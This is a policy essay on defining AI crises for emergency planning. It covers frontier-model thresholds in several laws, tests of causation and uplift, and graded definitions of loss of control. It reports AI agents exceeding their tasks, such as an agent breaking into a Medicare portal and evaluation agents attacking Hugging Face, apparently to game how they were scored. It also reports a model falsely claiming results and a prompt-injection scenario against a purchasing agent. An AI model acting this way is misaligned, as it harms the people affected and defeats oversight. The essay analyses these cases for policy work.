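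Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader version of this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They also consider electricity and the internet "normal", even though both transformed the world. They argue that AI will spread only as fast as people and organisations can change, which gives existing institutions time to adapt. They want governments to focus on resilience, so that societies can absorb many kinds of harm from AI, including kinds nobody predicted.

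They also think that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email often lacks the information to distinguish advertising from fraud, whereas a mail filter can check the link in the email. On this view, a government that built its crisis plan around AI models would be focusing on the wrong thing. Stopping the poisoner would be the responsibility of whoever controls the sale of dangerous chemicals, and the Medicare breach would be a reason to repair an old website.

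Australian experience gives this view some support. In May 2026 the Department of Home Affairs warned government bodies that frontier AI was cutting the time between the discovery of a software weakness and its use by attackers from days to hours. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the department advised them to get basic security right, such as by installing updates, and said they did not need the most advanced AI models to stay protected. In October, after researchers abroad had used AI to find weaknesses in a popular programming language, the government took down several websites and patched them, without needing a new category for the incident.

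The same advisory mentions a possible "vulnerability storm", in which people find new weaknesses faster than anyone can fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor's view depends on institutions having enough time to adapt, and such a storm would greatly reduce that time. But agencies would then need more and faster cyber defence, which is a reason for a bigger cyber team and not obviously for an AI plan.

### What AI changes for the people responding

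Australia's own list does not sort emergencies by their consequences alone, which weakens the all-hazards argument. A deliberate gas release in a station is a terrorist incident if the motive is ideological, but may be a public health crisis if it isn't. A blackout caused by a solar storm has much the same effect as any other, yet space weather has a separate plan. Planners evidently consider the cause when it changes who has to act or what they have to do. The useful question about AI is whether it changes those things too.

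An AI crisis can differ from an ordinary technology failure in that the developer is likely to hold much of the evidence. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, which had found it while reviewing what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026), by the charity Good Ancestors, argues that ministers cannot judge the danger from a model without information that governments do not currently have. It proposes a remedy based on aviation, where Australian law already requires people to report accidents and serious incidents.

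The developer may also be the only one who can stop the harm, by restricting the model or going back to an earlier version. The same model may be used in many places. Good Ancestors gives the example of one model used in energy, water, communications and transport, where a single fault could spread harm within hours.

All of this was also true of the CrowdStrike outage. The company knew what it had sent out, only the company could withdraw it, and the same file crashed computers on several continents. If these were the only reasons for an AI category, a plan for large software suppliers would work just as well and would cover more of the failures that have happened.

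When the OpenAI agent did not get what it was looking for from the health institute's site, it moved on to Medicare, whereas CrowdStrike's file could not look for another way in. A technician who blocks an agent like that has to consider where it will go next, and should probably ask the developer to stop it at the source before repairing anything else. CrowdStrike's engineers could have had little doubt about the remedy, because withdrawing a bad file hurts nobody. Switching off an AI model might leave hospitals without software they depend on, and going back to last month's version may not help if it behaves the same way. The developer may also never learn exactly why its model did something, whereas CrowdStrike's engineers could find the exact mistake in the file.

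It makes sense to treat AI as what distinguishes a crisis when knowing that AI was involved would change what responders do. It would change their response at the port, but they would handle the Tasmanian outage in nearly the same way. If it turned out that an AI system had written CrowdStrike's faulty file, the company's managers would want to know, but technicians would still have had to do the same work in July 2024.

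This test makes the category smaller than Grundy and Sadler want, and some of its results are uncomfortable. If the poisoner used an open-weight model on his own computer, the developer has no record of his questions and no way to cut him off. The police are then investigating a poisoning by someone who had good advice, and the all-hazards planners are mostly right about the case. Sometimes nobody has the evidence, as in another Good Ancestors scenario, where a foreign group rents computing power in Sydney to train and run a model that attacks banks. Australian intelligence traces the attacks to the data centre, but the operator can't tell which customer is responsible.

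### How Australia has answered

Australia began with an all-hazards approach, keeping AI incidents within its existing framework in the National AI Plan of December 2025. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources added only that the government would "consider" how that framework manages harms from AI. Three weeks later, Good Ancestors told the government that the plan "acknowledges the need" for a national AI crisis plan. The text does not go that far, because the government could consider who is responsible for what and still decide that nothing needs to change.

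Ministers described AI much as Narayanan and Kapoor did. In an April 2026 response to a Senate committee, the Australian Government compared it with electricity and the internet. Charlton said that existing regulators would pursue AI safety under existing laws, strengthened where necessary. But in the same speech he said that the most serious risks from AI "change the categories we use to think about technology altogether", which is close to what Grundy and Sadler said in February.

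The list of hazards still had no entry for AI in August 2026, although the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviews the framework every year. An earlier version of the framework set a precedent for adding one by giving cyber incidents their own annex.

After news of the Medicare breach, the government set up a taskforce in September to find out whether its processes suited cyber incidents involving AI, and commissioned a rapid review. The review's title still classes the breach as a cyber incident, though an "AI-driven" one, but the choice of reviewers was less traditional. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post, the Prime Minister's department ran the review with the cyber agencies and Services Australia, as well as the AI Safety Institute and the Office of AI, which the government had created in July to oversee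 national AI standards. This is roughly the mix of people Grundy and Sadler had asked for, although the group met three months after the breach.

In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government also plans a dedicated AI safety regulator, with penalties for companies that do not "rapidly" tell the government about cyber security incidents. It intends to put its national AI standards to parliament in 2027. The government has not released the full review, so outsiders can't see whether the reviewers thought the cyber arrangements had worked. Marles said the report showed that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now".

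The government has therefore moved much further towards treating AI separately when it regulates companies than when it decides who takes charge in an emergency. One recommendation, which could eventually connect the two, asks the government to consider compulsory reporting, within a fixed time, of AI safety incidents. These include "misaligned behaviour", meaning that a system acts on goals its makers did not intend. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty yet and has no start date. If it becomes law, the port's scheduling agent would be an obvious case to report, even though no intruder was involved. The chemistry answers might not be reportable, because the model that gave them was working as its developer intended. The recommendation's list of examples is explicitly incomplete, so whoever drafts the law will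 have to decide whether such cases count.

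## Whether the system has to be a frontier system

Grundy and Sadler's definition covers only frontier systems, so an official following it would have to find out which model was involved in an event, and how capable it was, before treating the event as an AI crisis.

The argument for requiring a frontier system is that only the most capable systems can add much to the harm that attackers or accidents could already cause. Poisoners could use chemistry textbooks and search engines long before they had chatbots, and a weak model that repeats a textbook adds little. If officials called in AI specialists whenever an investigation involved any model, the specialists would spend much of their time on events in which AI hardly mattered.

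### Are older models too weak to matter?

The evidence on hacking mostly supports the argument. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos to approved security partners. R&D World (2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 weaknesses in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier version of Claude had found. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, told the magazine that small models can't yet find security weaknesses on their own.

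Low prices may make up for some of that difference. The Chinese developer DeepSeek charges about $0.87 per million tokens (fragments of words) that its V4-Pro model writes, according to R&D World, while OpenAI charges $30 for GPT-5.5. An attacker could buy about 34 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with GPT-5.5. The extra attempts probably don't help with a task beyond the cheaper model, but they could help a lot with searching a large program for mistakes.

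A poisoner may also need much less help than a hacker. The man who poisoned a food supply with help from a three-year-old model already had a plan with one mistake in it, which a model could spot without being among the best in the world.

The argument also assumes that a given model becomes less dangerous as people adapt to it. This is roughly true of software. Once Mozilla has fixed those 271 weaknesses, a model that matches Mythos a year later won't find them in an up-to-date browser. But no similar fix can make people immune to a poison. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent in 2026 will be about as dangerous in 2029, unless governments have made the ingredients harder to buy.

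Requiring a frontier system makes even less sense for accidents, because the harm depends heavily on what people have connected the model to. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, includes among its examples OpenClaw, a platform that lets AI models operate a computer, and describes the models on such platforms as "sometimes frontier, sometimes not". The agent that misread a sensor and shut down a pumping station could have been running on either kind, and a weaker model might well misread sensors more often.

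### Among the best now, or above a fixed level

"Frontier" usually has a relative meaning, so a model can lose the title without changing at all.

On 15 May 2026, Sexton listed seven frontier models, including DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model. By September, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 and begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, and few people would still have ranked V4 among the world's best models. But the copies of V4 that people had downloaded in the spring had not changed, so a poisoner could still get any advice from them that they could have provided in May.

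V4 may not even have been at the frontier in May. A few weeks after Sexton's memo, R&D World judged that cheap open-weight models were below the level at which the US government would treat a model as frontier. "Among the best" could mean the best two models or the best twenty, so officials would have to agree on a number before using the phrase.

They would also have to agree on the date at which to judge whether a system is frontier. One tracker that R&D World cites put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. The Australian government heard about the Medicare breach roughly three months after it happened. With releases this frequent, a model that was at the frontier when it broke into a system could be behind it by the time the minister found out.

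An absolute test avoids these problems by setting a threshold for capability, or for a proxy, and counting every model above it. The usual objection is that more and more models will pass the threshold. Sexton, citing forecasts by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives figures of at least 30 models above the European Union's computing threshold by June 2025 and a projected 357 by 2030. This growth is a problem for a regulator, because every developer in the category has to write reports that somebody has to read. It matters much less for a crisis definition, which imposes no work on anyone until something has gone wrong. If 357 models could each help cause a disaster, an emergency plan should cover all of them.

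### How laws draw the line

Legislators usually rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which can be measured before anyone has tested what the model can do. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" under the EU AI Act if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, including any later fine-tuning by the developer.

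The European test is partly relative. The Act's explanatory text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, describes high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. A developer may contest the presumption by showing what its model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). So the developer of an older model could perhaps argue that newer models had surpassed it and that it no longer belonged in the category, even if it was just as dangerous as before.

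The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. According to an annex on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it may consider benchmark results, how autonomously the model works, which tools it can use and how many people use it. This makes the European test the most flexible of the four, but a designation takes time, and officials would need it before the crisis began.

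California has no such power to designate smaller models. A developer must report critical safety incidents that involve its frontier models, but for other models the law only encourages reports. The legislature wrote in SB 53 that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that the state might then need more legislation. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it applies to models at the frontier. If the legislature raises the threshold, models that are covered today will no longer be covered.

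A federal bill, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), uses money instead. It applies to AI systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing American cloud price. The company must also have made at least $500 million in the previous calendar year from the technology itself, together with its affiliates. (SB 53 has a $500 million test too, but it counts all of a company's revenue and only decides which developers have the heavier duties.)

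The bill doesn't specify whether "prevailing" means the price of computing at the time of training or the price today. Computing prices tend to fall, so if it means today's price, a system that cost $120 million to train would drop below the threshold once prices had fallen by 17 per cent. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, avoided this by using the price at the start of training, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The revenue test could also exclude a start-up's first model, which may be extremely capable but earned nothing the previous year.

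The Kill Switch bill covers companies that offer access through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. It probably wouldn't cover a developer that only publishes weights for download, although the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider how companies release weights when updating the definitions each year.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the only one of the four that starts from what a model can do. The director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of cyber capability. Developers take part voluntarily. The order has nothing comparable for biology, chemistry or loss of control, so a model that was highly capable with pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

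Outsiders can't check where the administration draws the line between frontier systems and others. In August, the administration said its framework was finished but would not disclose the contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In mid-October, it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Politico's sources said the vetting would exempt lower-cost AI software (Semafor, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*).

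Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a public benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect, but objects that secrecy also keeps the threshold from many of the security staff who protect critical infrastructure and might have to make the first call. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests what seems a sensible compromise, which is to keep the detailed tests classified and publish a simpler screen based on computing power or capability, much as export rules have long published the length of encryption keys they cover.

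Three invented models show how differently the tests can come out:

| Model | EU presumption | SB 53 | Kill Switch bill | US order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular hosted chatbot, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations for $250 million, which earned $2 billion last year and is poor at hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An open-weight model available only as a download, trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations for $50 million, very good at chemistry and poor at hacking | Yes | No | No | No |
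| A small general-purpose model, trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations for $10 million, which is superb at finding software weaknesses | No, but the Commission could designate it | No | No | Probably, if its developer takes part |

The chemistry model is perhaps the most worrying of the three because nobody can withdraw it, but only the European test covers it. These laws mostly determine which companies must give the government information or adopt safeguards. They were not designed to define a crisis, so copying their thresholds into an emergency plan would be a mistake.

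### Levels that developers set for themselves

Some developers measure the danger more directly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published safety policies and that nine of these used capability thresholds. Each threshold describes harm that a model could do or help a person do. When tests indicate that a model has reached the threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards.

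OpenAI has two such levels. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyber capability in *Path to Astra*, making it the first of the company's models to reach that level. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers. The version for the general public refuses advanced cyber requests.

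OpenAI's announcement was a warning about a model, and it didn't give governments an event to respond to. Similarly, when fire services declare a day of extreme fire danger, they put crews on standby and ban campfires, though there may be no fire.

The warning does change how seriously officials should take later incidents. If thieves copied Astra's weights, the government might immediately face a crisis, even if no one had yet used the model in an attack. The police could treat the theft of a mediocre model's weights as a commercial crime.

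Anthropic's capability levels show why a crisis definition shouldn't require a model to have reached a developer's threshold. Its older policy, which METR quotes, had one level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a higher level for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic now has separate levels for chemical and biological weapons, with CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but judged that it had not reached CB-2. If a well-funded group obtained that version and began making a known nerve agent, it would matter little to officials that the model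 was below CB-2.

For biological and chemical threats, a crisis definition could borrow these levels' baselines, which don't shift when competing models improve. OpenAI's High level compares the help a novice gets from a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. But each company sets its own levels, and a model that is Critical at OpenAI may have no rating at another company. DeepSeek was not among the twelve companies on METR's list.

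### Models that anyone can download

How much a frontier condition leaves out depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier measurement had put the lag at three months, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as widening slightly.

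The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't easily train their models to pass. It concludes that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag would really be nearly eight. The newsletter Interconnects puts the lag on Epoch's index at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It also warns that such comparisons use simple, standardised set-ups rather than the coding tools that developers train their models to work with.

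An average across many skills doesn't show when models will gain a particular dangerous one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The gap in chemistry could be smaller or larger.

Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026. If the averages are a fair guide to hacking, though, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between August and December. Closed models would have improved by then, so the new model would be behind the frontier when it was released. A definition that strictly required a frontier system would never cover it, even though it would give everyone with a suitable computer an ability that Anthropic had kept for approved partners.

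A supporter of the condition could reply that it works because of the lag. Defenders with early access to the closed model get several months to repair their software before attackers have anything as good. This is a strong argument for giving defenders early access, which may make a crisis less likely. But some hospitals will not have installed the repairs, and if an open-weight model then helps a gang shut down forty of them, the head start has not protected them and the government still has to respond.

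### Asking what the system contributed

The alternative is to drop the frontier condition and consider only what the AI system contributed to the threat. This classifies the earlier cases better, because it includes the one where an old model corrected the poisoner's plan and excludes the one where a leading chatbot fixed the grammar in a ransom note.

A definition based on how much a model helped is harder for officials to apply than one based on whether it is a frontier system. They can check whether a model is on a list of frontier systems, at least if the list is public, but it may take weeks to work out how much the model helped somebody. The difference is smaller in practice, because officials can't check the list until they know which model was involved. In the first hours of an attack, they may know only that some AI agent appears to be involved.

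A broader definition could also cover systems that nobody had in mind. If an aircraft whose autopilot uses machine learning crashes, AI may have contributed to hundreds of deaths. But air accident investigators already know how to deal with a faulty autopilot, and calling the crash an AI crisis would not help them. The test of whether knowing about the AI would change what responders do should exclude most such cases without anyone having to measure training compute.

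Frontier status is more useful for preparing for an event than for responding to one. A government can't keep in touch with everyone who has published a model, but it can keep emergency phone numbers for the dozen or so companies at the frontier, test their new models and ask them to report problems early. It could do this and still send the poisoning to its AI specialists, however old the model is.

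## What counts as involvement, and how harm is traced to a system

If officials ask what an AI system contributed to a threat, rather than how advanced it is, they need to know which kinds of contribution count. They also need a way to tell, often during the event, whether the system made one.

### Four roles a system can play

Grundy and Sadler's word "involved" could describe at least four different situations:

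- A person uses the system as a tool, and it does roughly what that person wants. The poisoner who asked a chatbot about chemistry is an example.
- An AI agent goes beyond its instructions. OpenAI's agent had the task of researching medical spending, and nobody had asked it to break into the Medicare portal.
- The system is a component of something larger, and it fails, like the agent that misread a sensor and shut down a pumping station.
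- The system is the target. Thieves copy a model's weights, or saboteurs disable the data centre it runs on.

The system's role affects what responders should do first. If a person is using the system as a tool, responders need to find that person, who can move to another model after the first developer blocks their account. If an agent has gone beyond its instructions, there may be nobody to arrest, and its developer or operator has to stop the agent itself. If a component fails, staff have to take over its work by hand. If the system is the target, it may be working perfectly, and responders have to restore the service or find out who has the stolen copy.

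A system can also play several roles in one event. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, and a hospital's AI purchasing agent reads the page and cancels an oxygen order. The agent was the attacker's target and then his tool, but the managers will see only an agent that has ignored its instructions. They would be right to switch it off, but other hospitals' agents could still read the page until somebody found it.

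Laws treat the roles differently. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer with a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would therefore not have to report the theft of its weights as such an incident until somebody was hurt.

### Disobedience and loss of control

People may still be able to easily stop an agent that goes beyond its instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose systems come to "operate outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. The report explicitly distinguishes these scenarios from the unintended behaviour that people already see in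 AI systems.

A single disobedient act usually does not meet the second half of this definition. The scheduling agent kept fuel tankers out of a port's queue for a week, but the port could switch it off once somebody worked out what it was doing. It would be different if the agent had copied itself onto computers in a dozen countries and restarted from another copy whenever somebody shut one down. Bengio and his co-authors judged in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the necessary abilities, such as evading oversight, but not at levels that would enable a loss of control.

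Other definitions cover far more cases. The AI Kill Switch bill in the US House of Representatives defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a covered system, outside structured testing, pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. This definition applies however easily people could stop the system, so if the port's agent were a covered system, it would qualify on its first day. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as the point where developers can no longer "reliably predict or steer" a system's behaviour. Developers cannot reliably predict everything today's models do, so on a strict reading they may already have lost control of all of them.

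Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, worry that without a usable definition people will raise false alarms about events that fall short of a loss of control. They suggest grading events by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. The mildest grade, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. The port's agent would be a deviation. The middle grade will probably be the most useful to emergency planners, because nobody could carry out a plan after human extinction.

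The cause of a loss of control may matter as much as its severity. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) calls a loss of control adversarial if an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental if it has a cause such as many agents interacting too fast for people to intervene. The case of the forty hospitals whose purchasing agents bought all the saline on the market would be closer to accidental. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. Distinguishing accidental from adversarial causes is useful to responders because cutting the connections between the agents should end an accidental event, while an adversarial system may adapt to whatever responders try.

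The narrow definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* seems best for classifying an event afterwards. It is less useful in the first hours, because nobody can tell that regaining control will be extremely costly until somebody has tried. Officials also have to rule out a person secretly directing the system before they can say it is outside *anyone's* control. An operator could check sooner whether an event meets the definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes it as a state where the operator can no longer prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes, or "revert the system to a previous safe state". An operator who tried to restore last week's version and found the agent still running could tell officials that afternoon.

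Anyone who learns of an AI loss of control incident must still decide how to respond. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

### Four tests of cause

If an AI agent breaks into a computer by itself, it caused the break-in. It is harder to tell whether a system caused harm when a person used it as a tool, or when a doctor made the final decision after reading its advice. Lawmakers and regulators have used at least four tests to decide.

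The first is the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened anyway. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats an AI incident or malfunction as causal if "without it, the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred", or probably would not have. This is a sensible start, but it counts too many things as causes. The poisoner could not have asked his question without a phone, so the phone passes the test too. The test can also miss systems that contributed. If two chatbots both gave him the answer he needed, neither was a but-for cause, because the other would have been enough.

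California's SB 53 avoids the problem of the two chatbots by defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to deaths, injuries or property damage above a set amount. Each chatbot could have contributed materially even though the other would have been enough on its own. But the law doesn't define "materially", and it excludes a risk that comes from information "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

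The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious damage to health or certain other harms. The European Commission's draft guidance gives the example of an AI system that misreads a medical scan, after which a doctor relies on the result and makes a wrong diagnosis. Because the draft explains the phrase with a but-for test, "indirectly" mostly serves to include harm that occurs through an intermediate step, such as the doctor's decision. The draft also limits the test to uses that the provider intended or could reasonably have foreseen, including misuse. It was written for high-risk systems, such as those used in medicine and recruitment, and the most powerful general-purpose models fall under a separate reporting duty.

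Under the Kill Switch bill, what counts as involvement depends on whether the system misbehaved. One of the incidents it covers is conduct "unintended by a developer or operator of such technology" that causes a minimum number of deaths or amount of economic damage. The US House text of the bill doesn't explain what "causes" means when a person also played a part.

The poisoning case shows fairly well how these tests differ. In this version, the man has tried for eight months to make a poison and failed because of a mistake in his method. He describes the method to one of the newest hosted models, which all the laws cover, and the model finds the mistake. He then poisons a food supply, and 60 people die. A textbook in his local library explains the correct method, but he has never opened it.

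| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Probably met | He had failed for eight months, and nothing suggests he was about to open the book |
| Material contribution | Uncertain | The model's help was plainly important, but the textbook may bring it under the exclusion for public information |
| Directly or indirectly leads to | Probably met | The harm ran through the man's decision, but it did follow from the answer, and developers can foresee this kind of misuse |
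| Unintended conduct that causes harm | Doubtful | The model answered a technical question, which its developer built it to do, and the man did the poisoning |

The textbook matters much more in California than in the EU. The man's lawyers, or the developer's, could argue that the model gave him no information he couldn't have found in a library. The counterargument is that the model diagnosed the error in *his* method, which no book could have done, even one that described a correct method. The law doesn't settle which comparison is right, and the answer might decide the case.

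The last result would change if the developer had trained the model to refuse such questions and the man had got round the refusal, because the model's answer would then be conduct that the developer did not intend. It seems odd to let an emergency plan depend on this, since the 60 people died either way and the man may be just as ready to try again. The bill's test works better for the pumping station or the port, where the system did something that nobody wanted.

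### How much difference the help made

Uplift can put a number on the but-for question. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time without AI help and 5% of the time with it. In 1,000 attempts, we would expect 20 successes without AI and 50 with it. The excess share is (5 − 2)/5 = 60%, or 30 of the 50 successes with AI.

If an attacker used AI and succeeded, the chance that the AI help was decisive is 60% only if two conditions hold.

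The 60% estimate assumes that people who use AI are otherwise like those who don't. If skilled attackers are more likely to use it, perhaps 4% of users would have succeeded without it, and the excess share falls to (5 − 4)/5 = 20%. If its users are mostly beginners, the true share could be well above 60%.

The 60% figure also assumes that the help never hinders anyone. Suppose bad advice from the model ruins 10 of the 20 attacks that would have worked without it. If there are still 50 successes in all, only 10 of them would have happened anyway, so the help was decisive in the other 40, or 80%. When the two groups are alike, 60% is therefore the lowest possible chance that the help was decisive.

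A court that asks whether something is more likely than not would accept a probability of 60% but reject anything below 50%. Under the same two conditions, AI help has to more than double the success rate, from 2% to over 4%, before it counts as the probable cause of any particular attack. An emergency planner shouldn't use this test, because a model that raises the rate from 2% to 3% would fail it in every case, since the excess share is only a third, but would still add ten successful attacks per thousand attempts.

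*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift in a real laboratory, using harmless tasks that together stood in for the work of making a virus. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices were randomly assigned to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. That is about four people and five people, too few to show whether AI helped or hindered.

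The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their 95% credible interval (the range that, according to the model, has a 95% chance of containing the true value) runs from 0.74 to 2.62. If the true value is 1.4, the excess share is about 29%. At 2.62 it would be about 62%, and at 0.74 AI help would make success less likely. The trial is therefore compatible with AI being decisive in most successes on these tasks, and also with it being useless.

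The trial gives even less guidance about newer models, because its participants used models from mid-2025 and developers have since released much more capable ones. A newer model might detect a mistake that an older one missed, or explain a technique well enough for a beginner to carry it out. It might also make little difference, if what beginners lack is hands-on practice. Someone would have to repeat the trial to find out. Even then, results from novices would be weak evidence of how much a model helps a trained biologist, who starts with a much better chance of success and may need help with only one step.

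In the poisoner's case, investigators would probably learn more from his conversations with the model than from how much it helps people on average. He failed for eight months and then succeeded within a week of the model's answer, which is strong evidence that the help mattered, even if the same model is useless to most people.

### Which system, who directed it, and did it matter?

To attribute harm to an AI system, investigators have to find out which system was involved, whether a person was directing it, and whether it made a difference to the outcome. They may be able to answer one of these questions on the first day and another only months later.

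Anthropic could answer the first question from its own records for an espionage campaign it reported in November 2025, because the attackers had used its Claude models. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes attempts to break into about thirty organisations, and says that a few succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a handful of important decisions. People still chose the targets, so Claude was their tool. Anthropic said with high confidence that the attackers belonged to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

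Outsiders had good reasons to be cautious about this account. Anthropic published little of the evidence behind its claim about China, and it left out technical details, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other companies could have looked for on their own networks. Security researchers told Ars Technica that they doubted attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Anthropic is probably right about which model the attackers used, since it could see their accounts, but its claim about who they were is harder for others to check.

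The 80 to 90% figure is no answer to the third question either, because it measures Claude's share of the work. A capable state group might have done the same work with its own staff, perhaps more slowly. The attackers relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can download. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so it evidently hindered the attackers at times. To measure the difference Claude made, one would need to know how many of the thirty organisations the attackers could have broken into without it.

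The Hugging Face break-in was almost the reverse. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely source. In an independent account published on 26 August, the testing organisation METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation was scored.

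In this case, identifying the system took a week. Nobody needed an uplift study after that, because the attack would not have happened without the agents. Determining whether a human had directed them took longest. An agent that attacks a company on its own initiative may leave much the same traces as one directed by a criminal. Investigators need the agents' records to tell the difference, and OpenAI held those records.

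The case also exposes a weakness in the US House of Representatives text of the Kill Switch bill, a draft dated 13 July, the last day of the attack. The draft excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which would hardly cover a break-in at another company, but it doesn't define other structured testing. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents were taking part in an evaluation and that the exclusion therefore applies. It would be better to apply the exclusion only while the effects stay inside the test.

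Investigators may never fully learn why a model acted as it did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that responsibility for harm may be spread across developers, application builders and users. The law firm act legal warns in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and "easily lost, overwritten, or fragmented".

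Responders can destroy evidence by restoring an earlier version of a model or wiping a server. Article 73 of the EU AI Act therefore requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect later findings about the cause. In a fast-moving crisis, a provider should not leave a dangerous agent running so that investigators can study it. But it can usually save the logs and a copy of the model before making changes, and emergency plans should include this step.

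### Whether attribution has to come first

Officials may have good reason to establish AI's part in an event before they declare an AI crisis. If they blame the wrong model and its developer switches it off, the shutdown may disable hospital software while the real attack continues. Accusing another country too early could be worse. Chatham House cites COVID-19, when disputed accounts of the virus's origin fed political division and conspiracy theories and made it harder to build a better response for next time. It recommends that governments investigate jointly and build their own forensic capacity.

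But these are arguments against particular measures, such as a shutdown or a public accusation. They don't show that officials should wait to declare a crisis. Australia's definition doesn't require that, since it depends on the response an event needs and hardly at all on the cause.

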